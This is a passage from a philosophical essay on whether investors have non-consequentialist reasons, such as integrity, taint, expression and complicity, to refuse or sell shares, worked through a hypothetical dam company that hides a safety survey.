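An investor can face the same objection. Suppose the bank offers the trustee 15% of the dam company, enough to decide a close vote on whether to spend $40 million strengthening the dam. She would vote for it. The only other bidder plans to vote against it and take the money as dividends. She wants nothing to do with the company, so she declines, the other bidder buys the stake, and the dam isn't strengthened. Five thousand people live below it. If a collapse would kill them all, and the work would have cut the chance of one from 2% to 1%, her refusal raises the expected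 number of deaths by 50.

Critics call refusals like this morally self-indulgent, meaning that the refuser cares more about her own purity than about the people her choice affects. Williams answered the charge in a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence* (1981). He assumes that the refuser knows beyond reasonable doubt that something worse will follow. Some people argue that there is no point in giving in to hijackers because they won't keep their promises, but Williams calls that argument a cop-out when it is used as a general defence.

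Williams answers that self-indulgence is a matter of motive, so nobody can infer it from the result alone. A generous person thinks about what somebody needs, while a self-indulgent one thinks about her own generosity and enjoys expressing it. Williams compares a man who acts out of love for Isolde with one who acts out of concern for his image of himself as a great Tristan. Utilitarians can be self-indulgent too, for example if they abandon someone who depends on them because they like to see themselves as servants of the general good. A man who gets himself killed doing what he takes to be his duty may be foolish, but it would be strange to call him self-indulgent.

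The refuser typically thinks that even if others do this, it won't come about through her. That sounds like a thought about herself, but Williams replies that it isn't a motive at all, because anyone who thinks it must have some other motive for refusing. She may be horrified by what the weapons do, or she may refuse to let other people's threats and offers push her into taking part. She may also fear moral pollution, a fear that Williams says can invite an accusation of cowardice.

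This is a difficulty for the argument from taint. A trustee who declines the dam shares to stay untainted is thinking mainly about herself, so Williams's defence doesn't obviously cover her. It does cover a trustee who declines because the managers are gambling with the lives of the people downstream, even if declining keeps her untainted too.

A similar problem seems to arise for someone who refuses for the sake of her integrity. Williams avoids it by denying that integrity is a motive, or even a virtue. Generous people characteristically think about other people's needs, but integrity has no characteristic thought. People show it when they act on other things they care about. So if someone asks the trustee why she declined, "to keep my integrity" is a poor answer, and she would do better to talk about the town.

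As Williams admits, it is often hard to tell which motive a person is acting on, even in one's own case. One piece of evidence is what the refuser gives up. George gives up a salary he needs, although his wife and children lose by this too. A trustee may give up nothing of her own, because any loss falls on the savers.

### When the stakes are high

Williams's answer clears some refusers of a bad motive, but it doesn't show that they were right to refuse. If Jim refuses out of plain horror at shooting a bound man, without a thought for his own virtue, he isn't self-indulgent. But nineteen people die whom he could have saved, and their relatives can truthfully say so.

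Williams also argues from character. It is good that some people have a deep horror of killing, and nobody can have that horror while being ready to drop it whenever killing would lead to a better outcome overall. This gives us a reason to think well of Jim, and perhaps to be glad that most people are like him, but it doesn't show that the horror should never give way. A person can override it in one terrible emergency without doing so every time the numbers are slightly better. Williams himself thought that Jim should probably shoot.

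He also asked, about Jim, how far an objection to killing people is really an objection to their being killed, and this question may be more useful here. If Jim mainly objects to people being killed, his own commitment supports shooting one villager to save nineteen. The same question applies to George, who presumably opposes chemical weapons largely because of what they do to people. If the rival would soon finish a weapon that would kill 100,000 people, and George could prevent this by taking the job, his commitment would give him a strong reason to take it. Williams's verdict on George is plausible partly because so little seems to depend on George's refusal. The rival will probably work faster, but on research that may never hurt anyone.

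Williams suggests that it may also matter whether the people at risk are actual and present, like the villagers, or hypothetical, future or elsewhere. Refusing is easier when the people who might die are strangers living below a dam, but if the probabilities are reliable, it is hard to see why their distance should make their deaths count for much less. The trustee who could decide the vote objects to the company because it endangers the town, and she could make the town safer by buying the shares. She might reasonably feel reluctant, but avoiding that feeling seems far less important than preventing 50 expected deaths.

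Few investors are in her position. When the trustee declines to buy a thousandth of the company and an equally passive investor buys it instead, the town is as safe as before. Her savers might lose a little if the replacement investment does worse. A critic can call her refusal pointless, but can't say that it harms the people downstream.

Critics sometimes say both that refusing is useless, because someone else will buy the shares, and that it is harmful, because the other buyer will be worse. These claims can't both be true of the same shares. To show that a refusal does harm, a critic has to show that the other buyer is less scrupulous and that the shares carry enough power for this to matter. This is more plausible for an investor with a large early stake and a board seat, as a safety-minded backer of an AI company might have, than for a fund with a small holding.

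### Whose commitment, and to what

Integrity gives a reason only to someone who already has the relevant commitment. The rival chemist betrays no commitment by taking the job, so if he ought to refuse, it must be for some other reason. A trustee who has never thought about dams can't use her integrity to decide whether to object to them. Calhoun's account has the same limit, since the trustee needs a judgement before she can stand by it. On a board of nine trustees, perhaps two will have campaigned against dams, so it is unclear whether the fund as a whole has any such commitment.

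Integrity can also support a misguided commitment. Suppose an investor who has campaigned against vaccines for twenty years refuses to hold shares in a company that makes them. Her cause is as central to her life as George's is to his, and she has lost friends and jobs over it. On Williams's account, she seems to have the same kind of reason to refuse as he does.

Philosophers have proposed tests for such cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mark Halfon accepts that even a genocidal Nazi could in principle have integrity, though he thinks it very unlikely. Lynne McFall requires a commitment that a reasonable person could accept as important, but she allows that someone who kills people to stop them burning books might have personal integrity, though not moral integrity. Elizabeth Ashford defends a stricter kind, which requires a sure grasp of one's real moral obligations.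 Weithman similarly holds that a person who stands by a false judgement about what to do isn't displaying integrity, even if the mistake isn't her fault.

The stricter the test for integrity, the less integrity adds to the reasons for refusing. If the vaccine campaigner lacks integrity because she is wrong about vaccines, then whether she has a reason to refuse depends on the facts about vaccines, not on her twenty years of campaigning. On a looser test she has integrity, and other people can respect her for it while thinking her refusal is a mistake.

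Mills and Saprai take a middle position and ask whether it is reasonable for the person to hold the commitment. This test suits dangers that experts disagree about, because an investor often has to decide before anyone knows who is right. But in such cases it may be just as reasonable for another investor to hold the opposite view and buy the shares.

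## What investing and refusing to invest express

An expressive reason is a reason to do something, or not to do it, because of the attitude the act conveys or embodies. Unlike a reason of integrity, it can apply to a trustee who has never thought about dams. Suppose she knows that the managers hid the survey. If buying the shares would mean treating the danger to the town as unimportant, she has a reason not to buy them.

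### Expression and signalling

Some acts make little sense except as expressions. Bennett, in *Desert and Dissociation*, gives the example of Christians who kneel in church, making themselves low to capture their belief that they are in the presence of something far above them. They kneel mainly to do justice to the situation by marking it as out of the ordinary, rather than to bring anything about. Parents do the same when they embrace a child who has come home. Bennett distinguishes this from a looser sense of expression, in which behaviour expresses whatever state of mind causes it. A trembling hand expresses fear only in the looser sense, because people don't tremble in order to do justice to a danger.

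A signal is valuable because of its effect on an audience. Suppose the trustee's fund announces that it has turned down the dam shares, hoping to attract savers who care about safety. If no savers hear about it, the announcement has failed. A widow who lays flowers on her husband's grave, however, expresses her grief even if nobody sees her. She may also want the neighbours to notice, so one act can be both an expression and a signal. One way to separate her reasons is to ask which would remain if she knew that nobody would find out. A wish to signal is a difference-making reason, so it would give her no reason to go in that case.

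Philosophers give different reasons why an expression should matter apart from its effects. Robert Nozick used the term "symbolic utility" for the value an act has because of what it stands for. For example, a man who has given up drinking might pour his last bottle down the sink. He would be just as sober if he gave it to a friend, but pouring it away stands for his new life. Turning down the dam shares could similarly stand for protecting the town and take on some of the value of doing so. But almost anything can stand for almost anything in somebody's mind, and the trustee might come to feel that she had done something for the town when she hadn't.

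Elizabeth Anderson holds that people's actions should adequately express how they value other people. On this view, the trustee should ask whether she could buy the shares and still value the townspeople as she ought to. This also helps with the charge of self-indulgence, because the question is about the town, not her own gesture.

### Protest without hope of success

Hill (1991), in *Symbolic protest and calculated silence*, asks whether there is any point in protesting against an injustice when the wrongdoers won't listen and the protest may do as much harm as good in the long run. Some people admire the protester because they think one can't stand by in silence. Others think she is foolish and suspect her of a self-righteous wish to be pure or to look pure. Bennett reports that Hill is one of several philosophers who defend her, arguing that protest frees her from a compromised position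 in which she would merely be acquiescing in the wrong.

*Symbolic Value* (Adams 1997) discusses a case from the life of Dietrich Bonhoeffer, a German theologian who led resistance to Hitler in the Protestant church. In June 1940, Bonhoeffer was in a seaside café with his friend Eberhard Bethge when a loudspeaker announced that France had surrendered. The other customers jumped up and sang. Bonhoeffer gave the Hitler salute and whispered to Bethge to do the same. He later told Bethge that they would have to run risks for very different things, but not for that salute. Bonhoeffer went on to join a conspiracy to kill Hitler, and the Nazis executed him for it.

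Adams admires Bonhoeffer and doesn't claim that he should have refused to salute. But Adams would like the story better without the salute, and he thinks refusing would also have been admirable, even though it probably wouldn't have done any good. Bonhoeffer told many lies as a conspirator, and Adams finds most of them much easier to accept than the salute, so the value of truthfulness can't explain his view. His explanation is that the salute expresses loyalty to Nazism, and that a large part of virtue is being for good things and against bad ones. People can be against something without showing it, but Adams thinks this is difficult. Someone who hides all signs of his opposition for years may begin to wonder whether he is really opposed or only wishes he were.

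Adams considers the objection that this is a selfish reason, since what a person stands for matters mainly to her own life. He replies that people care about one another as partners and friends, as well as for what they can get from one another, so it matters to them what others are for and against. This seems right in the case of the town. Suppose a man who lives below the dam learns that the trustee read the survey and bought the shares anyway. He would have good reason to resent her, even though he is in no more danger than before.

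Flanigan (2023) makes a similar point about victims who fight back against an attacker they have no hope of stopping. Many philosophers justify this as another kind of self-defence, in which the victim protects her honour or dignity. Flanigan argues that the victim's resistance is a protest, not a defence of anything, and that it expresses her rejection of the wrong done to her. If this is correct, an expressive reason can be strong enough to justify harming someone, at least for a victim. The trustee is not a victim, but she doesn't need as strong a justification, because declining shares harms nobody.

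### Dissociation and its limits

Bennett explains more exactly why staying on ordinary terms with a wrongdoer might be a fault. He imagines a man with few other options who takes a job as a close assistant to a powerful man he knows is a sexual predator. The assistant thinks his employer deserves blame, but has to laugh at the employer's jokes and treat him as a decent person. The assistant feels compromised, and Bennett thinks this is reasonable because the victims could justifiably reproach him.

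Dissociation means distancing oneself from a wrongdoer or a wrong to mark what was done as wrong. Bennett argues for it by comparing it with other responses. Doing nothing doesn't mark the wrong. Rewarding the wrongdoer doesn't fit what he did, and flogging him has no intelligible connection with it. Casting him out for good is almost always excessive, since people who do serious wrong still respond to moral considerations in most of their lives. Withdrawing some of the usual respect and goodwill for a time is fitting, because the wrongdoer still belongs to the moral community but has broken its basic terms. If someone should dissociate and doesn't, he remains associated with the wrong and, on Bennett's account, becomes partly complicit in it.

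This idea of complicity is broader than Mellema's, because the assistant could be complicit in assaults that he did nothing to cause. Similarly, an investor could be complicit through a purchase that gives the company no money. The idea also suggests that she should not exclude a company permanently. If the dam company published the survey, strengthened the dam and replaced the managers who had hidden the survey, she would no longer have this reason to refuse to invest.

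Like taint, dissociation needs a limit, since nobody can keep a distance from every wrongdoer. Bennett suggests that the duty to dissociate falls on people with standing to blame the wrongdoer, meaning that his conduct is their business, but he doesn't work out who these people are. A shareholder seems to qualify because she owns part of the company. The trustee who has only been offered shares has a weaker connection. But the bank is asking her to begin a relationship with the company, and it would be odd to say that its conduct becomes her business only after she agrees.

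Adams also says that a symbolic act can lose its value if it does too much harm to the things it is supposed to stand for. If Bonhoeffer could have ensured that a coup succeeded by pretending to be a Nazi, Adams thinks it would have been irresponsible of him to refuse the salute. The same is true of the trustee who could have decided the vote on strengthening the dam. Refusing to buy the shares would leave the town in more danger, so it would be a poor way of expressing concern for the people who live there. Integrity could give her reasons both for and against buying the shares, but the value of those people's lives gives her an expressive reason to buy them.

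### What buying a share expresses

A sceptic can accept everything Adams says about Bonhoeffer and still deny that it applies to investors, because buying a share, unlike the Hitler salute, doesn't exist to express loyalty. On this view, a buyer only predicts that the shares will be worth more than she pays.

Adams himself draws a distinction between evidence and testimony that helps the sceptic. A student who leaves a lamp burning on his desk while he goes to the cinema may mislead people into thinking he is working, but he hasn't lied, because a burning lamp isn't testimony. Testimony requires a convention, such as a language, by which people understand what a sign commits them to. A share purchase looks more like the lamp. It is evidence that the buyer expects a profit, but no convention makes it a statement that she approves of the company. Activists sometimes buy a few shares so that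 they can criticise the directors at the annual meeting, and nobody accuses them of contradicting themselves.

So buying a share doesn't generally express approval, but it may still express more than a forecast. Suppose a man bets a friend $1,000 that the dam will collapse within ten years. He is only making a prediction, and the bet doesn't affect the dam, but many people would find it callous because he is treating other people's danger as nothing more than a chance to make money. They would think worse of it if he knew about the hidden survey, and worse still if he placed the bet without warning anyone.

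A shareholder usually hopes the dam will stand, so her position is not as bad as this man's. But suppose the trustee reads the survey, works out that lawsuits might cost the company $300 million, and offers less for the shares as a result. If the danger to the town affects her decision only through the lawsuits, her purchase embodies indifference to the people who live there. Liberman (2019), in *But I Voted for Him for Other Reasons!*, argues that people can be blameworthy for failing to condemn something obviously bad, as when someone hears that a factory uses child slaves and feels nothing. The trustee seems open to the same criticism, but a saver who has never heard of the dam company is not, even if her pension fund owns its shares.

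What a purchase expresses therefore depends on what the buyer knows and how she decides, which matters when a company is hazardous but has done nothing wrong. If the dam's managers have published every survey and taken proper precautions, there is no wrongdoer to dissociate from. The trustee could still show disregard for the town by buying without asking about its safety. But if she studies the evidence and honestly concludes that the electricity justifies the risk, her purchase doesn't seem to express a bad attitude. When there is a hazard but no wrongdoing, the expressive reason seems to require her to take the danger seriously, but it may not require her to refuse.

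### Buying "for other reasons"

An investor may say that she supports one part of a company's work and deplores another. Suppose the dam supplies clean electricity to 200,000 homes, and the trustee says she is buying the shares because of the electricity, despite the hidden survey.

Liberman examines defences of this kind as voters, sports fans and film lovers use them. She models her doctrine of double endorsement on the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even though it would be wrong to aim at it. Her doctrine holds that a person may sometimes endorse a thing for its good features while opposing its bad ones, even though it would be wrong to endorse the bad ones directly. She uses "endorse" to mean supporting something in a way that affirms that one values it. She applies the doctrine to cases where the endorsement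 has no serious effects, such as watching a Harvey Weinstein film on a service that pays a flat fee however many people watch it. A small purchase of existing shares is a similar case.

The person must oppose the bad features, not just be neutral about them. She also can't rely on ignorance that comes from laziness or wishful thinking. Liberman sets three further conditions for a trustee who meets these requirements.

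The good and bad features have to be separable: the bad ones must not be part of what people in that society generally take the good ones to mean. Liberman thinks one can admire a statue of George Washington for his generalship and for giving up power peacefully, because people don't understand these achievements in terms of the slaves he owned. She thinks one can't admire a Confederate monument only as a symbol of states' rights, because the Southern states wanted those rights to keep slavery. By this test, clean electricity is separable from a hidden survey. But the test gives an odd result for secret wrongs. Liberman says Volkswagen's social meaning doesn't include Hitler, who founded it, partly because few people know that he did. If so, the better the dam company's managers keep their secret, the more easily the company passes the test, even though the trustee knows what they did.

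The good features must also significantly outweigh the bad ones, and the bad ones can't be overwhelmingly bad. Liberman doesn't think both can always be measured on one scale, so she suggests judging each by its own standard. Electricity for 200,000 homes is a considerable good. But the managers have left the residents at risk of drowning and denied them the chance to move away. People could reasonably disagree about whether the electricity outweighs this.

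Finally, the person's choice has to be constrained, meaning that every other option with the same good features also has the bad ones or is too burdensome. Liberman says that someone who just wants to laugh can find comedians who don't harass women, so he can't use this defence for watching one who does. Most investors are in the same position. The trustee can get a return from thousands of other companies, and she can support clean electricity by investing in others that produce it. She would have a better case if only this company were developing some valuable technology. A saver whose employer offers only one pension fund also has a better case.

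The trustee could reply that she never endorsed the company because she only wanted the return. Liberman agrees that engaging with something doesn't always mean endorsing it. Her examples include friends who watch a bad film to make fun of it and a student who has to watch a racist film for a class. Whether someone endorses a thing depends on their state of mind, so the trustee may be right that she didn't endorse the company. But if she bought the shares knowing about the survey and cared only about the return, she is admitting that she was indifferent to the wrong.

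### Whether the meanings are only conventions

Brennan and Jaworski (2015), in *Markets without Symbolic Limits*, argue against objections to buying and selling certain things that are based on the attitude such trade communicates. Sparks (2017), in *Can't Buy Me Love*, mentions blood, kidneys, sex and surrogacy as examples of such things.

Brennan and Jaworski argue that societies construct the meaning of money and markets, and could have constructed it differently. Cash can seem a cold wedding gift in one country and be the normal one in another. They also argue that the meanings people give to markets can be harmful. Suppose paying kidney donors would save a thousand patients a year, but people oppose it because they think payment disrespects the human body. A thousand people would then die each year because of a convention. Brennan and Jaworski conclude that in such cases people should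 criticise the convention rather than the market.

They wrote about what people may buy and sell, but one can extend the argument to investors. Suppose the trustee's savers believe that owning dam shares insults the town, and that avoiding the shares costs them $2 million without making anyone safer. By the same reasoning, the savers should stop seeing an insult in the shares and keep the $2 million.

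Layman (2016), in *Expressive Objections to Markets*, accepts that the symbols are conventional and matter less than the benefits of markets. But he denies that this defeats the objections, because many of the objections are that some transactions embody a wrong stance towards the thing for sale, whatever they symbolise. This reply works well for the trustee who treated the town's danger only as a legal cost. She would have disregarded the town whatever her society's conventions about shares.

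Others look for a message that doesn't vary between societies. Booth (2018), in *The Real Symbolic Limit of Markets*, argues that selling certain goods necessarily signals something that people ought not to signal. As Jonker explains the idea, accepting a market price for a good communicates that it can be compared with other things by price. This may be plausible for kidneys or votes, but it helps less here, because the trustee who accepts a price for the dam shares has compared them with other investments and hasn't put a price on anybody's life.

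*Impure Semiotic Objections to Markets* defends objections in which the message causes, constitutes or involves some further wrong, and holds that these are the strongest objections and the ones that critics of markets actually make. If the town's residents felt abandoned when they learned who had bought the shares, the message would have caused harm, and the reason against buying would be difference-making. But if buying the shares was itself a way of insulting them, the reason would still be expressive.

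The dependence on convention doesn't by itself defeat the expressive argument. Adams accepts that gestures such as the salute get their meaning from convention, but he thinks it is naturally good to express opposition to evil, whatever form this takes. He even thinks people need conventions to oppose most evils at all. A dog can dislike harsh treatment, but it can't be against cruelty in general, because it has no symbols for taking that stand.

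But if the form is conventional, people can ask for a cheaper one, which makes the objection at least as serious for refusals as for purchases. An investor usually buys shares for the money, whereas someone who refuses them for expressive reasons relies on what her refusal means. If the trustee could condemn the managers in a free open letter, it is unclear why her savers should pay $2 million for her to condemn them by refusing. She can answer that a letter isn't an adequate substitute if she also buys the shares. On Bennett's account, distance fits wrongdoing in a way that ordinary business relations don't, so a critical letter from a willing new investor would conflict with her purchase. This answer explains why refusing might be worth something, but not why it would be worth $2 million.

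Brennan and Jaworski's objection depends on how much people lose by keeping the convention, so it is much weaker when they lose little by refusing to invest. It is most persuasive when patients die for lack of kidneys. If the trustee can replace the dam shares with others that are equally good for her savers, nobody loses anything by keeping the convention, and she has no need to revise it.

### Secret, announced and misread refusals

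Suppose the trustee turns down the bank's offer because of the hidden survey and never tells anyone why. Her refusal has no value as a signal, but it can still have value as an expression, because an expression doesn't need an audience. *Civil Disobedience in a Constitutional Democracy* points out that a young man who secretly evades the draft can achieve his purpose of avoiding complicity even if nobody finds out, while someone who breaks the law in protest has to act in public. Similarly, the trustee's secret refusal can dissociate her from the company, but it can't serve as a protest.

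Millions of people don't own the dam company's shares, and most of them express nothing by it. The trustee's case is different because she had the chance to buy them and declined for a reason that concerned the town. Because the difference depends partly on her reason, it can be hard to tell whether a refusal expresses anything when she keeps that reason secret. She may not know herself if she also thought the shares were overpriced.

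If the trustee publishes her reason for refusing, she removes the doubt about what her refusal means, and it becomes testimony in Adams's sense. Doing so may also influence other investors or damage the company's reputation, which would give her a difference-making reason to speak publicly. The announcement brings back the suspicion of self-righteousness that Hill describes, since the fund may be looking for praise. But the expressive reason remains even if the fund wants praise, just as the widow may be grieving even if she wishes to be noticed.

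Now suppose the fund already owns the shares and sells all $10 million of them without explanation. Other traders notice, assume that the trustee expects poor profits, and sell too. She meant to distance the fund from the managers, so the sale has failed badly as a signal.

Whether the trustee's sale has also failed as an expression depends on who decides what an act means. Liberman says that endorsement depends on a person's state of mind, so an observer can't always tell whether it has happened. But she also says that individuals can't choose what their symbols mean. Swastikas are an old religious sign of good fortune, but a Buddhist temple in Berlin that displayed them would convey the Nazi meaning whatever the monks intended. People sell shares to pay school fees, to make bets or to protest, so a sale has no such fixed meaning, and the traders' mistake doesn't turn the trustee's sale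 into a bet. She has still dissociated the fund from the company, but she hasn't protested, and to do that she has to explain why she sold.

In this case she has a stronger reason to speak, because the town still doesn't know about the survey. *Silence as complicity and action as silence* (2024) starts from the idea that silence can amount to complicity, and its examples include people who knew of negligence inside a company and said nothing. If the trustee sells the shares without telling the residents about the survey, she acknowledges the wrong only privately. Telling them would help them far more than selling would, and it would express her concern for them much better.

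The trustee's refusal to buy the company's shares need not be empty even if, as a critic might also point out, she heats her offices with its electricity. Bennett recommends only a partial withdrawal, so a person can break one tie with a wrongdoer and keep another. Liberman's condition about constrained choice explains why she might reasonably treat the two ties differently. If the dam company is the only supplier in the area, she has to buy its electricity or go without, but she can easily buy other companies' shares.

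She is harder to defend if she could switch to another supplier for an extra $10 a month and doesn't. Her monthly bill pays the company directly, whereas buying its existing shares from another investor would not. If she gives up the shares at no cost to herself but keeps buying the electricity to save $10 a month, people may reasonably doubt that she minds very much about the survey.

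## Buying, holding and selling: which financial ties matter

The trustee gives the dam company money when she pays her electricity bill, but not when she buys its existing shares from another investor. Buying the shares does, however, make her one of the company's owners, with a board that acts for her and a reason to hope the company does well. Philosophers who write about investing disagree about which of these features matters. They mostly write about complicity, asking when an investor is responsible for what a company does, but their answers also help show when taint, integrity and expression give the trustee a reason to refuse.

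### Supplying money

In *The ethics of investing*, William Irvine (1987) thought the real objection to investing in evil companies was that investors enable them to do wrong. He rejected the popular views that such investments are always wrong and that investors do wrong by taking steps to benefit from other people's wrongdoing.

No single investor enables a large company to do anything, so Irvine asked what would happen if many people made the same sort of investment. If that would enable others to do wrong, an investor who makes it can be accused of wrongdoing herself. The test applies even though another bidder would take the trustee's allotment of new shares, because the company would get no money if all the bidders refused. Mildenberger (2019), in *Investing and Intentions in Financial Markets*, reports that Irvine applied the test to existing shares too, since demand for them encourages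 companies to issue new ones.

The step from what many people would do to what one person should do is weak. If everyone in the town went to the same café at noon, people would get crushed, but that gives nobody a reason to stay away on an ordinary day. The result also depends on what counts as the same sort of investment. If many people bought dam shares, the company could expand, but if they bought them to vote for publishing the survey, the managers would probably lose their jobs.

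Basing responsibility only on who supplied money also seems to pick out the wrong people. Suppose a woman bought new shares in 1990, when the company was raising money to build the dam, and sold them in 1995. Most of today's shareholders bought from other investors and paid the company nothing. The managers hid the survey last year. On this view, she is more responsible for the concealment than today's shareholders who paid the company nothing, which is hard to believe.

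Larmer (1997), in *The Ethics of Investing*, replied that Irvine was too quick to reject the principle about evil companies, and that Irvine's own principle presupposes it. When many people invest in a company that does wrong, they nearly always help it to do wrong, so Irvine's test condemns most of the investments that the simpler principle condemns. But the two principles can differ on investors who buy shares to reform a company. The simpler principle also leaves unclear what is wrong with an investment that doesn't help the company.

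Irvine seems right that benefiting from a wrong doesn't make an investor responsible for it. Suppose a bank agrees to pay a trader whatever he would have earned on $10 million of dam shares, and buys no shares to cover the deal. He gains from the money saved by hiding the survey, just as a shareholder would, but he has no dealings with the company. He may be callous, like the man who bet that the dam would collapse, but it would be odd to say he shares responsibility for what the managers did.

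### Acting on the shareholder's behalf

Unlike the trader, a shareholder has a board of directors who are supposed to act for her. Langtry (2002), in *The Ethics of Shareholding*, bases an argument on this, which in shortened form goes as follows:

1. It is generally wrong to let people carry out a series of wrongs on your behalf if you can prevent this without violating their rights.
2. A company's board pursues its mission and sets its policies on behalf of each shareholder.
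3. A small investor can't stop a company from doing wrong, but she can make sure that it doesn't do wrong on her behalf. The only way to do this is not to buy the shares.
4. So it is wrong to buy shares in a company that persistently does wrong, unless you are able and willing to stop it.

This is the kind of reason the trustee was looking for, because it applies even if her refusal doesn't change what the company does. It also lets her buy the 15% stake that would decide the vote on strengthening the dam.

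The second premise is the most doubtful. Langtry thinks people who buy shares authorise the board to act as their agent, whether or not they mean to. If Alice asks Beryl to buy her a luxury car and Beryl chooses a Jaguar, Beryl has bought the Jaguar on Alice's behalf, although Alice didn't choose the make. But if Beryl speeds while delivering a message for Alice and causes an accident, she probably wasn't speeding on Alice's behalf, because people who appoint an agent normally rule out illegal or immoral methods. A crime boss who sends someone to collect a debt can't rely on this limit if his gang always uses violence. Langtry thinks a board can similarly remove the usual limits on its employees by tolerating misconduct it knows about.

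So if one manager hid the survey against company policy, he may not have done it on the shareholders' behalf. But if the directors found out two years ago and still haven't told the town, it is much harder to say that the survey isn't being hidden on the shareholders' behalf.

Langtry argues that the board must act for each shareholder, including those who disagree with it, because "the shareholders collectively" is not a separate body that could appoint an agent. He compares this to a court, whose decisions carry the authority of the whole court, not just the judges who voted for them. But people don't usually hold a judge responsible for a ruling she dissented from. A shareholder who votes against the directors and says why might be in the same position.

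Langtry also considers a shareholder who writes to the board that it has her authority only if it permits no pattern of wrongdoing. If the board ignores her condition, its authority from her should lapse. He replies that this is impossible, because the board is the agent of every shareholder for as long as they own shares. But whether the board remains her agent is the point in dispute. For readers who aren't persuaded, he offers a weaker conclusion that is easier to defend: a small investor shouldn't buy the shares unless she takes active and adequate steps to distance herself from the wrongdoing.

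Some critics would say that buying shares on an exchange doesn't authorise anyone to do anything. Langtry replies that people who sign a contract without reading it are still bound by its terms. But the contract does contain those terms, whereas it is disputed whether buying a share includes any authorisation. The argument also applies only to wrongdoing. Langtry sets aside companies that do serious, unjustified harm without clearly acting wrongly, so a trustee who knows only that the dam is dangerous can't rely on his conclusion.

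According to Mildenberger, Sandbu also thinks some investments are objectionable because the investor is complicit in wrongdoing, rather than because she benefits from it or enables it, and he discusses how investors delegate their agency. This approach suggests a difference between shareholders and lenders. A company's founders set it up to pursue their aims and appoint people to run it for them, and later shareholders take over the founders' position. A lender only makes a contract with the company. If an investor is complicit because the company acts on her behalf, shareholders should bear more responsibility than lenders.

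But lenders can have more influence than shareholders. A bank that lends the dam company $200 million can require the company to publish every survey before it gets the money, while someone who owns a thousandth of the shares can vote for publication and be outvoted. It would be strange if the bank were less responsible than the shareholder just because nobody at the company represents the bank.

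### When nearly everyone invests

Langtry extends his argument to funds. He thinks investors do nothing wrong if their fund holds shares in a badly behaved company because of an isolated mistake. But suppose a fund chooses companies on purely financial grounds, and its board can foresee that it will end up with shares in tobacco growers, weapons sellers and whaling fleets. Langtry thinks the board does wrong on behalf of everyone who invests in the fund. If he is right, most people who choose an ordinary index fund are acting wrongly.

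He makes an exception for some people whose jobs require them to join a particular pension scheme, as Australian academics' jobs did. They would lose their jobs if they refused. They may still have a duty to press the scheme to screen its investments, just as someone who misses a wedding for a good reason may still owe the couple an apology.

One could go further and argue that if taking part in a modern economy makes people share responsibility for what companies do, almost everyone who invests in the usual ways is involved in something immoral and could avoid it only by withdrawing completely. A softer version would add that shareholder activism can be a worthwhile way of taking part in a deeply flawed system, much as voting can be in a flawed democracy. But responsibility that everyone shares, like taint that spreads to everyone, gives the trustee no particular reason to avoid the dam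 company. Activism is also hardly possible for a saver with $10 of its shares in an index fund.

In *The Ethics of Investing*, Sandberg (2008) thinks that refusing to hold bad companies is too rigid, and that neither refusal nor activism is effective for individual investors. One alternative he defends is to earn as much as possible and give the money to good causes. His objection about effectiveness doesn't count against someone who refuses for reasons that don't depend on effects. It is a more serious problem for activism, because activists usually hope to change something.

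### Hoping for the company's success

Mildenberger argues that how tainted an investment is also depends on what the investor intends and foresees. He imagines a company that dumps nuclear waste in the sea, and uses the legal philosopher Antony Duff's work on accomplices to distinguish four investors. One wants the company to dump the waste. Another doesn't want this for its own sake, but supports it because it increases his dividends. A third only foresees that his money will help the company do it, and the fourth has no idea that it will.

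Mildenberger also thinks that bad intentions can taint an investment in a company that does nothing wrong. In his example, a technology company is considering making weapons, and a large investor buys its shares to encourage the plan, hoping for huge dividends. The company decides against making them, but he thinks the investment is still tainted.

But people can have these intentions without having invested anything. A retired manager who sold all his shares years ago might hope more than anyone that the town never learns about the survey. The comparison with accomplices is also awkward when the investor buys existing shares, because the purchase may not help the company. Someone who leaves a ladder out for a burglar who never comes has shown something bad about himself, but he isn't an accomplice to a burglary.

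Hoping for a company's success is therefore a better basis for reasons of integrity and expression than for complicity. This hope matters to investing because owning shares gives people a reason to want the company to succeed. If the trustee's fund owns $10 million of dam shares, and their price may fall when the survey comes out, she could begin to wish that the survey would stay hidden, even if she isn't wicked.

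### Cahn's puzzle about selling

In 1987, the philosopher Steven Cahn posed a puzzle for people who think that it is wrong to own certain shares. His argument concerned companies that invested in South Africa. Gordon and Sadowsky (1989), in *Morally Principled Divestiture?*, set it out in steps, which for the dam company become:

1. It is immoral to own shares in the dam company.
2. It is immoral to entangle someone else in an immoral action.
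3. Nobody can sell shares unless someone else buys them.
4. So anyone who sells dam shares entangles the buyer in something immoral.
5. So it is immoral to sell dam shares.

Cahn (2024), in *On Divestiture*, compares an investor who sells shares to a family that gets rid of a dangerous toy by selling it to another family. As Gordon and Sadowsky emphasise, he didn't claim that owning the shares is immoral. People who believe it is face a puzzle, because it seems to follow that they may neither keep their shares nor sell them.

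#### The buyer is responsible

A buyer who knows what the company does decides for himself, unlike parents who don't realise that a toy is dangerous. But if only the trustee knows about the hidden survey, the buyer is much more like those parents. He could lose a lot of money when the survey comes out, and in many countries it is illegal to sell shares on the basis of such information. She would need to make sure that the survey was public before she sold.

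Even when the buyer knows everything, the seller plays a part in his purchase. Gordon and Sadowsky contrast her with someone who resigns from an immoral job. The employer may hire a replacement, but that is the employer's own decision, whereas the seller's action directly entangles the buyer. She can answer that he would have bought the same number of shares from someone else. On a busy exchange this is probably true, but she can't easily use it as an excuse, because the same reasoning seems to let her buy shares whenever someone else would have bought them.

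She would do better to say that a willing buyer bears most of the responsibility for becoming an owner. This may not excuse her completely, just as a customer's willingness doesn't excuse a drug dealer. But if she keeps the shares, she goes on doing what she thinks is wrong, whereas selling them is a single act with an eager buyer. Gordon and Sadowsky report that Kerry Walters defended divestment as perhaps the best that someone can do in a bad situation. They object that this doesn't solve Cahn's puzzle, because it replaces the view of divestment that gave rise to the puzzle. They are right about the logic, but an investor who has to do something with her shares may reasonably settle for the lesser wrong.

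#### The aim is pressure

According to Gordon and Sadowsky, Daniel Cohen replied that divestment was a means of putting pressure on the South African government, not an end in itself or a way to keep investors pure. Gordon and Sadowsky answer that people can judge a means by more than whether it works. If it is wrong to entangle the buyer, the seller's good aim may not justify the sale.

Cohen's reply also makes the reason for selling depend on the difference selling would make. That doesn't help the trustee, because selling a thousandth of the shares would put almost no pressure on the dam company.

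#### Giving up the shares

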